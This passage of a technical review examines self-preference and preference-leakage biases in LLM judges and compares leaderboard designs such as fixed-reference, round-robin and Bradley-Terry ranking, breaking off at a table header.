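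They also tried false labels. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not control for which summary was better, so their evidence of bias is indirect. If two models agree when judging the same pair of summaries, the scores they give their own summaries add up to one. The actual scores added up to more than one, so on some articles both models preferred their own summaries. At least one of them must have been wrong, but the total does not show which.

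### When the judge is simply better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in maths pairs with exactly one right answer, it was correct 97% of the time.

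That figure mostly reflects how good the model is at maths. If a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, it would be right 95% of the time by always picking that answer. Pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong are a better test of bias. Qwen2.5 72B still picked its own answer in 86% of those pairs in maths and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but tended to pick them more often when they did.

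In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check one requirement at a time, such as whether a program passes a particular test. If a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. On simple writing instructions, such as using no commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and chance could explain most of the differences from 1.

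The 20-fold ratio compares failures on different tests. GPT-5 rarely fails, and the tests it fails are probably harder than the ones weaker models fail, which would make its failures harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that a preference remains when they control for difficulty. They also found that the preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when judges checked requirements, which is a problem for pairwise leaderboards. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the preference but did not remove it.

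### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

A judge that gets a problem wrong may support a wrong answer whoever wrote it, because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate this from self-preference:

1. Take the prompts on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer. In maths and programming, the team checks the answers directly. On AlpacaEval's prompts, three other models vote.
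2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same reference on the same prompt, and have the judge compare again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For judge J, another model K and reference R, the difference on prompt x is

Δ(x) = s(x, J's answer, R's answer) − s(x, K's answer, R's answer),

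where s is the probability that J prefers the first of the two answers. If several other models also lost on that prompt, the team averages over them. The mean of Δ over all the prompts is the judge's excess support for its own losing answers, and a paired t-test checks whether it is above zero.

The AlpacaEval answers and votes came from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, who had defined self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate three outside models give it. By that measure, the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. But a judge that guesses gives itself about 50%. If the outside models gave it 8%, the gap would be 42 points without any self-preference. The replacement test suggests that this is what happened:

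| Judge | Support for its own losing answers | Support for other models' losing answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

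Qwen2.5 7B supported its own losing answers 37.6% of the time, but it supported other models' losing answers almost as often, so only 4.9 points of that figure depend on the answer being its own. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference is 22.9 points, more than half of its rate of support for its own losing answers. Among the Qwen judges, the larger models supported losing answers less often, but a larger share of that support was specific to their own answers.

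Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The published results show that this figure is a simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 tests, leaving out four on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the excess was negative, but capping them at 100% only lowers the average to about 85%. The average reduction was 79% on AlpacaEval, and for Qwen2.5 32B it was 47%. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular judge, especially a strong one.

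About half the results also lost statistical significance, but some of the tests were too small to show that the judges were unbiased. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had an excess of 9.4 points in maths, which narrowly missed significance with only 29 problems.

On news summaries the excess was negative. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries about 20 points less support than it gave the replacements. The replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better summaries even though they also lost to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that two losing answers can differ in quality, but they found that the judges and the models supplying replacements had similar win rates overall, and that stricter matching of the answers gave similar results.

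The test shows that judges give other models' losing answers nearly as much support as their own, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is the reason. A judge that confidently prefers long answers could produce the same result. The test also weakens the case for one proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges supported their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In the replacement test, reasoning had no consistent effect, and with reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B's excess in maths was 18.9 points, about twice as high as without it.

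Another way to control for quality is to use only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. The differences ranged from +0.31 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An average across models can therefore be near zero even when some strongly favour their own answers and others strongly disfavour them.

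### Eight judges rank the same medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a consistent preference in newer models. They put 620 questions from practising US physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, scoring them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranking them from best to worst. The judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, and produced 4,960 rankings.

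For each answer, the team calculated

rank bias = (average place given by the seven other judges) − (place given by the answer's own judge).

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. As in the four-family experiment, comparing judges' rankings of the same answer cancels out the effect of its quality. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

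| Judge | Rank bias | Rivals beaten according to itself | Rivals beaten according to the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | 50% |
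| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% | 14% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because each place in a ranking of eight corresponds to one of seven comparisons. The other judges rate GPT-5.6 Sol as average, but it beats almost 90% of its rivals when it is the judge. Claude Opus 5 gives itself an even higher win rate, but the other judges also rank it first.

Guessing cannot explain these results, although it did explain the smallest Qwen judge's result on AlpacaEval. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. That would raise the two Qwen models, which the other judges rank near the bottom, and lower Claude Opus 5. It would barely move GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other judges rank near the middle.

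Physicians had not finished checking the rankings, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers highly. But all eight can't be right, because the places in any ranking of eight average 4.5, and the judges put their own answers at 3.4 on average. Whatever the correct ranking is, the eight judges placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average. The physicians' verdicts would help show which judges did so.

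Changes to the set-up made little difference. On 100 questions without the scoring criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. On 200 questions with the models' names shown, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. But in 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 depending on the length of the conversation.

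Much of a judge's preference for its own answers may extend to answers from its model family. The two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate preference for a model's own answers from preference for its family. But if the 1.27 is a plain average over both judges, the two published averages imply that a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges do, and that its sibling ranks it about 1.2 places higher. Shared style or shared medical opinions would then explain most of the effect, and judges would hardly need to recognise their own work to produce it.

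### What happens when judges see a label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose a set of 20, 30 times. All ten then scored the resulting 300 sets on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

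Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6 35B scored its own 0.90 lower. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every set similar scores. Like judges that guess, such judges can look biased because they don't mark down their own weak work. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant average self-preference, but the judges differed considerably.

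The team then gave each judge pairs of sets it had scored nearly equally, one chosen by the judge and one by another model. This time a label described each set as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of who had chosen them. Six judges both raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered those of the rest. In a similar test on research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

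These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly weakened the preference, but the two studies used different labels. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that a set was its own, whereas Ansari and colleagues showed model names, which carry reputations and which a judge may not connect with itself. Pairwise leaderboards normally hide the author, so labels should matter little there unless an answer names the model that wrote it.

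### What the definitions mean for a leaderboard

The replacement test measures whether a judge favours an answer because the answer is its own. The medical study measures how much a judge's view of its own answers differs from other judges' views, whatever the reason. A leaderboard can be unfair even if the replacement test finds no such favouritism.

Suppose the judge competes with a rival on 100 problems, and the reference answers are all correct. Each solves 80, but they fail on different problems. The judge recognises mistakes on problems it can solve and guesses on the 20 it can't.

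- The judge's own answers tie with the reference on 80 problems and win half of the other 20 by luck, for a win rate of 50%.
- The rival ties on the 60 problems that both solved and wins half of the 20 that only it solved. It loses all 20 that only the judge solved, because the judge spots those mistakes. Its win rate is 40%.

The judge leads an equally good rival by ten points. The replacement test would show zero excess, because the judge would also guess about other models' wrong answers to those 20 problems. Outside judges that knew the right answers would give both models 40%, so comparing the judge's scores with theirs would reveal the unfair lead. That comparison is only as reliable as the outside judges, and it can make a judge that guesses look like one that favours itself.

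Removing the judge from the ranking solves this problem, and studies of alignment methods rarely rank the judge anyway. But AlpacaEval's judge also supplies the reference output. If the judge favours the reference by a constant amount, the order of the models doesn't change. The order can change if some models solve problems the judge cannot, because the judge misses those improvements.

Suppose two methods are each compared with the judge's own answers on 100 problems. Method A solves ten problems that the judge failed and fails five that it solved. Method B solves two that the judge failed and fails two that it solved. All other problems are ties. A perfect judge gives A 52.5% and B 50%. If the judge sides with its own wrong answers 86% of the time, as Qwen2.5 72B did in maths, A gets 43.9% and B gets 48.3%, which ranks the worse method first.

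Using another model's answers as the reference would remove any preference for the judge's own work, but the judge would still struggle to grade answers to problems it can't solve. AlpacaEval's mostly simple prompts probably include few such problems, and Arena-Hard's technical prompts include more. A model that makes the same mistakes as the judge also benefits, which is one way training on the judge's outputs could raise a score.

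## Models trained on the judge's own outputs

Many training datasets contain answers or verdicts from a strong commercial model, and a model trained on them may learn to write in a style that model rates highly. If the same commercial model later serves as the judge, it may score the trained model's answers higher than they deserve. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage* and measured it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

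### Three teachers and their students

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as both teachers and judges. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for alignment research. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, to reproduce each teacher's answers. They chose versions without earlier instruction training because that training might have included another model's outputs. Each base model thus produced three students that differed only in their teacher, and all three judges compared those students in pairs.

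The leakage score covers two students and their two teachers:

score = ½ × [(w₁ − m₁)/m₁ + (w₂ − m₂)/m₂].

Here w₁ is the first student's win rate from its own teacher, and m₁ is the average of its win rates from both teachers. The second student's w₂ and m₂ are defined the same way.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentage differences, 18.4%. If there are no ties and the students are about equally strong, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3 points.

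| Base model | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

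Among the three original judges, leakage is large for pairs that include Gemini and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. In each match, one of the three judges taught neither student. If we treat that judge as neutral, the win rates in the paper's first version imply that Gemini overrated its own students on AlpacaEval by 17.6 points, averaged over its four matches. GPT-4o overrated its students by 1.3 points, and Llama underrated its students by 0.3. Almost all the leakage on AlpacaEval therefore came from Gemini's judging. Leakage also occurred without Gemini when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was added, with scores for the pair of GPT-4o and Claude of 10.4% for Mistral students and 11.7% for Qwen students.

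Li and colleagues suggest that leakage is higher on Arena-Hard because its questions are harder. A simpler explanation is that Arena-Hard allows ties, which they did not count towards either model's win rate. This lowers the win rates and so increases the percentage differences between them. With ties counted as half a win, the average Arena-Hard leakage score for the four pairs that include Gemini falls from 26.1% to 16.8%, slightly below AlpacaEval's 18.8%.

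The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording those instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, so differences of a few points between conditions mean little.

### Closer and more distant relatives

Using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the team then varied how the judges were related to the teachers.

| Relation of the judge to the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
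|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher is the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher is the judge's student, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The leakage barely weakened with this extra step. A model can therefore benefit from its relation to a judge even if its developers never used that judge's outputs directly.

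In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged student models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This resembles a common research setup in which one GPT model generates the training data and another judges the resulting model.

The judges from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the low score of 2.8% to differences in architecture and training data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly picked answers by position on AlpacaEval, which would push the leakage score towards zero regardless of any bias towards related models. The result is therefore weak evidence that using a judge from a different series avoids leakage.

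### How the preference reaches the student

Supervised fine-tuning produced a much higher average score (23.6%) than DPO (5.2%). For DPO, the team first trained the model on human-written examples, then had each teacher choose between two answers to each prompt. The students therefore learned which answers their teacher preferred, but did not copy its writing. When the team put four of the teacher's answers into the prompt without any training, the score was −2.7%.

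Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. The team kept the training set at 30,000 examples and replaced some of the teacher's answers with answers written by humans or by a mix of other models. It found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper claimed that larger students show more leakage, based on one Mistral and one Qwen model. Later tests of 13 students suggested the opposite. The average leakage score fell from 26.8% for a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to 23.4% for one with eight billion, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. But the trend is uneven, and even the lowest of the 13 scores is 23.4%, so a student's size matters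 much less than how it was trained.

Judges can favour their students, the models trained on their outputs, without recognising them. When asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' styles were therefore clearly distinct, and a judge can respond to a style without identifying its source.

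In another test, the team rewrote the answers to remove the teacher's style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. Removing style or formatting reduced leakage the most, and changing the wording did little. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students also adopt their teachers' value preferences, even from training data without any opinion questions.

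Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions (7.7%) and highest on programming questions (31.4%). Li and colleagues conclude that subjective questions are more vulnerable, but this conclusion depends on counting programming as subjective, even though code can be tested.

### Are the students simply better?

A good judge could be right to prefer models trained on its own outputs, since a strong teacher model might produce strong students. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on search and text-generation systems, reports that systems tuned towards an LLM judge's preferences also improve according to human assessors. But it warns that once developers across a field do this, the leaderboard no longer measures what they intended.

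Like the four-family experiment, the leakage experiment compares judges on the same answers, so better students alone cannot produce a large leakage score. But neither experiment shows which judge is closer to what people want. For example, GPT-4o might prefer cautious answers and Gemini detailed ones, and the students trained on each judge's outputs might learn to write that way.

Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. In its two matches, Gemini gave its students win rates 12.8 and 18.9 points higher than the annotators did. GPT-4o gave its students 5.4 and 5.8 points more, while Llama gave its students 10.1 points less in one match and 3.0 more in the other. With 100 questions, each human win rate has a sampling error of about 5 points, so only Gemini's bias is clear.

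*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, measures how much more a judge favors a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The subtraction removes errors that all judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The result was positive for most pairs of related models, but the test covers models from the same family, not models trained on the judge's outputs.

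One small study found no consistent sign that a judge favours models trained on a related model's outputs. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000 to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. They rose in three of 14 tests and fell in six. But even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's answers, so the models may have learned its style before the first measurement. The judges also scored answers one at a time, which may be less prone to this preference than comparing answers directly.

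Evidence from real leaderboards is also thin. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena. Three Vicuna models, which they count as students of the GPT family, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. That is a total of four places, which many other differences between the leaderboards could explain.

### What cancels between variants of one base model

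UltraFeedback, the source of the prompts in the leakage experiment, is also a widely used preference dataset. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), it contains 255,864 answers from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In the usual version, the highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes the rejected one.

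*Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) is typical of the studies that use the UltraFeedback dataset. It trains Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on the dataset's preference pairs and reports their AlpacaEval 2 scores, so GPT-4 models supply the labels, the reference answers and the verdicts. The labels also reflect GPT-4's own preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that, on 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 68.6% of the time.

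Training on the judge's outputs does not necessarily distort a comparison between training objectives. If DPO and a new variant start from the same base model and train on the same preference pairs, a constant bonus from the judge cancels out when they are compared, as in the simple model of family preference.

The bonus no longer cancels when the compared models were trained on different data. MIPO also uses a second dataset, in which Llama 3 wrote the answers and a separate reward model scored them. A model trained on GPT-4's labels might beat one trained on this second dataset because of its relation to the judge. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) avoided this problem when comparing data sources by relabeling the UltraFeedback pairs with one reward model, so that all the labels came from the same source.

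Studies of data selection are especially vulnerable to this bias because they compare datasets. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised a model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.0 points, while DPO on randomly chosen pairs from a new pool of answers raised it by 7.7. We can't tell from the score alone how much of that difference comes from better data and how much from data closer to the judge's preferences.

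The size of the bonus may differ even between models trained on identical data. A training objective that fits GPT-4's labels more closely also makes the model learn more of GPT-4's peculiarities, which a GPT-4 judge would score as improvements. No experiment described here isolates this effect.

The leakage scores give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. In the example with GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval, the two judges' verdicts differ by 0.75 in log-odds, or 0.37 per judge if both are equally biased. A bonus of 0.37 would raise a model's win rate from 25% to nearly 33%. For DPO, where the students learned only from labels, the AlpacaEval leakage score was 2.7%, which corresponds to about one percentage point at the same win rate. A score that small could be due to chance, but one point is twice CPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

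### Remedies

Li and colleagues tested several corrections with GPT-4 as the judge, using answer pairs that people had already judged. They measured error bias, which is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 picked the related answer although people preferred the other, minus the share in which it made the opposite mistake. A value of zero means that the two mistakes are equally common.

| Correction | Error bias (points) |
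|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One general correction for bias | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last method helped much, and it needs a separate set of comparable examples to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing did not help, although removing style had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment. The paper also describes the test pairs inconsistently. In the main text, the pairs include an answer from one of GPT-4's students, while in the appendix, they compare GPT-4's own answers with its students'. If the appendix is correct, the test would measure GPT-4's preference for itself, not for its students.

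Choosing an unrelated judge is simpler, and some researchers already do so. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses GLM-5.1, which comes from a different family than the ranked model and the models that wrote its guidance. An unrelated judge may be less accurate, however. GLM-5.1 picked the known better answer in only 60% to 70% of pairs on three small test sets. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses three judges from families unrelated to both teacher and student, and treats a finding as reliable only if it holds with each judge alone. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) checks its AlpacaEval results with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, so it cannot rule out a preference that GPT models share.

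A judge may not be independent of the model it scores, even if they come from different developers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that small judges trained on a strong model's verdicts learn to favour that model's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself.

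Because developers rarely disclose their training data, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses models' mistakes to look for relations between them. Two unrelated models will often fail the same hard question but should rarely fail the same easy one. Across 18 models, pairs that shared more failures on easy questions than expected also tended to approve more of each other's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Giving less weight to judges that resembled the tested model or one another raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. The method relies on questions with known answers, so it would not detect a relation between two models that share only a writing style.

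## Fixed reference, round robin and Bradley-Terry compared for ranking alignment methods

A judge's bias towards related models affects its verdicts whichever models it compares. Other distortions depend on which pairs a leaderboard compares and how it turns the verdicts into scores. In the two simplest designs, fixed reference and round robin, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models in the same order as counting wins.

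### When Bradley-Terry scores change nothing

Suppose a model meets only the reference, on N prompts, and wins a share w of them. Its score s affects no other comparison, so the fit chooses the s that maximizes

N·w·log p + N·(1 − w)·log(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(r − s)).

The maximum is at p = w, which gives

s − r = log(w / (1 − w)).

A model's Bradley-Terry score, measured from the reference, is the log-odds of its win rate. Win rates of 60%, 40% and 20% become scores of 70, −70 and −241 Elo points. Log-odds rise with the win rate, so the order stays the same. The fit also can't separate models on a saturated leaderboard. As Fang and colleagues note, a competitor that wins every comparison gets an infinite score and one that loses every comparison gets minus infinity, so two models that lose to the reference on every prompt remain tied.

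When every comparison is against the same reference, switching from raw win rates to Bradley-Terry can change only the reference's place in the ranking. If three models win 60%, 30% and 20% of their comparisons with the reference, it wins 63% of all its comparisons. Raw win rates therefore put it first, while Bradley-Terry puts it behind the model that beat it. Gao and colleagues included their reference, the March 2023 GPT-4, among the 18 models they ranked. This probably explains why they found small differences between the two methods, usually in the order of a single pair of models.

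In a round robin where every pair meets on the same N prompts, setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each model i:

total wins of i = N × (sum over all opponents j of 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))).

The fitted scores must therefore reproduce every model's total number of wins. If A has a higher score than B, then A has a better fitted chance than B against every third model, and a better than even chance against B. This gives A a larger fitted total of wins, so A must also have more actual wins. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models by total wins.

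Gao and colleagues' results fit this derivation. With win-or-loss verdicts, Bradley-Terry and the plain win ratio agreed equally well with Arena for all 12 judges on both AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's prompts. With five-level verdicts, the two methods differed because a clear win counts several times, which gives some pairs more weight than others.

### How the pool of models affects the order

In a round robin, a model's total wins divided by its number of opponents is its average win rate against them. A round robin therefore averages results over references as WildBench does, but uses every model as a reference instead of just three.

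The average depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose three models are compared on 100 prompts per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Someone then submits an exact copy of one of them. The copy gets the same results as the original against the other two models, and the copy and the original split their match 50 to 50.

| Models in the pool | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Order |
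|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 100 | 100 | All tied |
| With a copy of A | 150 | 140 | 160 | C, A, B |
| With a copy of B | 160 | 150 | 140 | A, B, C |
| With a copy of C | 140 | 160 | 150 | B, C, A |

Adding a copy of A, B or C puts the model that beats it in first place. The three resulting orders match those from using A, B or C as the only reference, because a copy gives one opponent more weight. On a leaderboard with many variants of one base model, a round robin therefore moves towards the ranking produced by using that base model as the reference.

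If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, adding copies of a model could not change the expected ranking, because the stronger of two models would do better against every opponent. Copies can change the ranking only when results between whole models are intransitive. This intransitivity is usually mild in practice and matters most when two models are almost tied.

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, avoids the effect by comparing each new model with the same 20 anchor models. It fits each new model's score separately, reusing stored verdicts between the anchors. Later submissions can't change a model's score, and no single anchor decides it. The paper reports small differences between the rankings by score and by win rate, which it attributes to wins over strong anchors counting for more. But if the anchors' scores stayed fixed and every anchor supplied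 the same number of verdicts, all wins would count equally. The differences must come from refitting the anchors with each new model's results, or from comparisons that the judge refused to make.

Bradley-Terry can rank models differently from raw win rates when some pairs are compared more often than others, because it adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. That adjustment is the main reason to use it, but it assumes that a single score captures each model's strength. When results are intransitive, this assumption fails, and a model's rank also depends on which opponents it was compared with.

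### What each design costs

The table shows the number of verdicts for 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The fixed reference is one of the 20. The tournament is Swim, in which the number of opponents for each new model grows with the logarithm of the pool size. Judging each pair in both answer orders would double every figure.

| Design | Pairings | Verdicts | Verdicts to add a 21st model |
|---|---|---|---|
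| Fixed reference | 19 | 15,295 | 805 |
| Swim tournament | 65 | 52,325 | 4,025 |
| Full round robin | 190 | 152,950 | 16,100 |

The gap grows with the number of models. For 100 models, the three designs need 99, 567 and 4,950 pairings. *Auto-Arena* (2024), an early automatic leaderboard in which models debate each other before a committee of five judge models, was also designed for logarithmic growth. Its main experiment with nine models cost about $45.

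At the roughly $10 per model that Liu and colleagues give for AlpacaEval, a full round robin of 20 models would cost about $1,900. Using Gemma 4 31B, a newer judge with downloadable weights, would reduce that to about $38 at the price *JudgeArena* lists, $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts. Gemma tied for the highest agreement with human voters among the ten judge set-ups tested there, although agreement was low for all of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

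A fixed reference requires relatively few verdicts, but it uses them inefficiently. Each verdict gives information about only one ranked model, whereas a comparison between two ranked models gives information about both. Suppose a leaderboard spreads the same 15,295 verdicts evenly over all 190 pairs, about 80 prompts for each. If the models are equally strong, the sampling error of the gap between any two of them falls from 17 Elo points to 12. In general, spreading the verdicts this way halves the variance, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. The reduction is larger when the reference is much stronger than the ranked models.

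It is best to spread a fixed number of comparisons over many prompts. Gao and colleagues held the total number of verdicts constant and found that agreement with Arena fell as they made more comparisons per prompt on fewer prompts. This is probably because a model's answer to a prompt is reused in all of its comparisons on that prompt, so one unlucky answer counts against the model many times. With the number of verdicts that a fixed reference needs for 805 prompts, a full round robin could cover only 80.

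With 20 models, a knockout tournament on each prompt also needs just 19 comparisons. The judge compares models in pairs, the winners go on to the next round, and the leaderboard fits scores to all the results. Every match is between ranked models, but the matches are spread very unevenly among them. With 16 models, eight play only once on each prompt and the two finalists play four times, so a knockout is better at finding the best model than at ordering the rest.

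The closest evidence on knockouts comes from *ArenaRL* (2026), in which a judge ranks eight attempts at the same task and the ranking serves as the reward for training an AI agent. A round robin of eight takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout takes seven, plus some comparisons with an anchor to seed the bracket. Agents trained with the seeded knockout had an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for the round robin. Swiss-system and double-elimination tournaments did worse. These results are only indirect evidence that the knockout ranked the attempts correctly, because they measure how well the trained agents performed.

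### How much the design matters compared with the judge

Gao and colleagues varied the judge, the prompts and the design while ranking the same 18 models. The table gives Kendall's tau between each resulting ranking and Arena's human ranking, using Bradley-Terry scores and simple verdicts. The reference is the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts, round robin | AlpacaEval prompts, fixed reference | Arena-Hard prompts, round robin | Arena-Hard prompts, fixed reference |
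|---|---|---|---|---|
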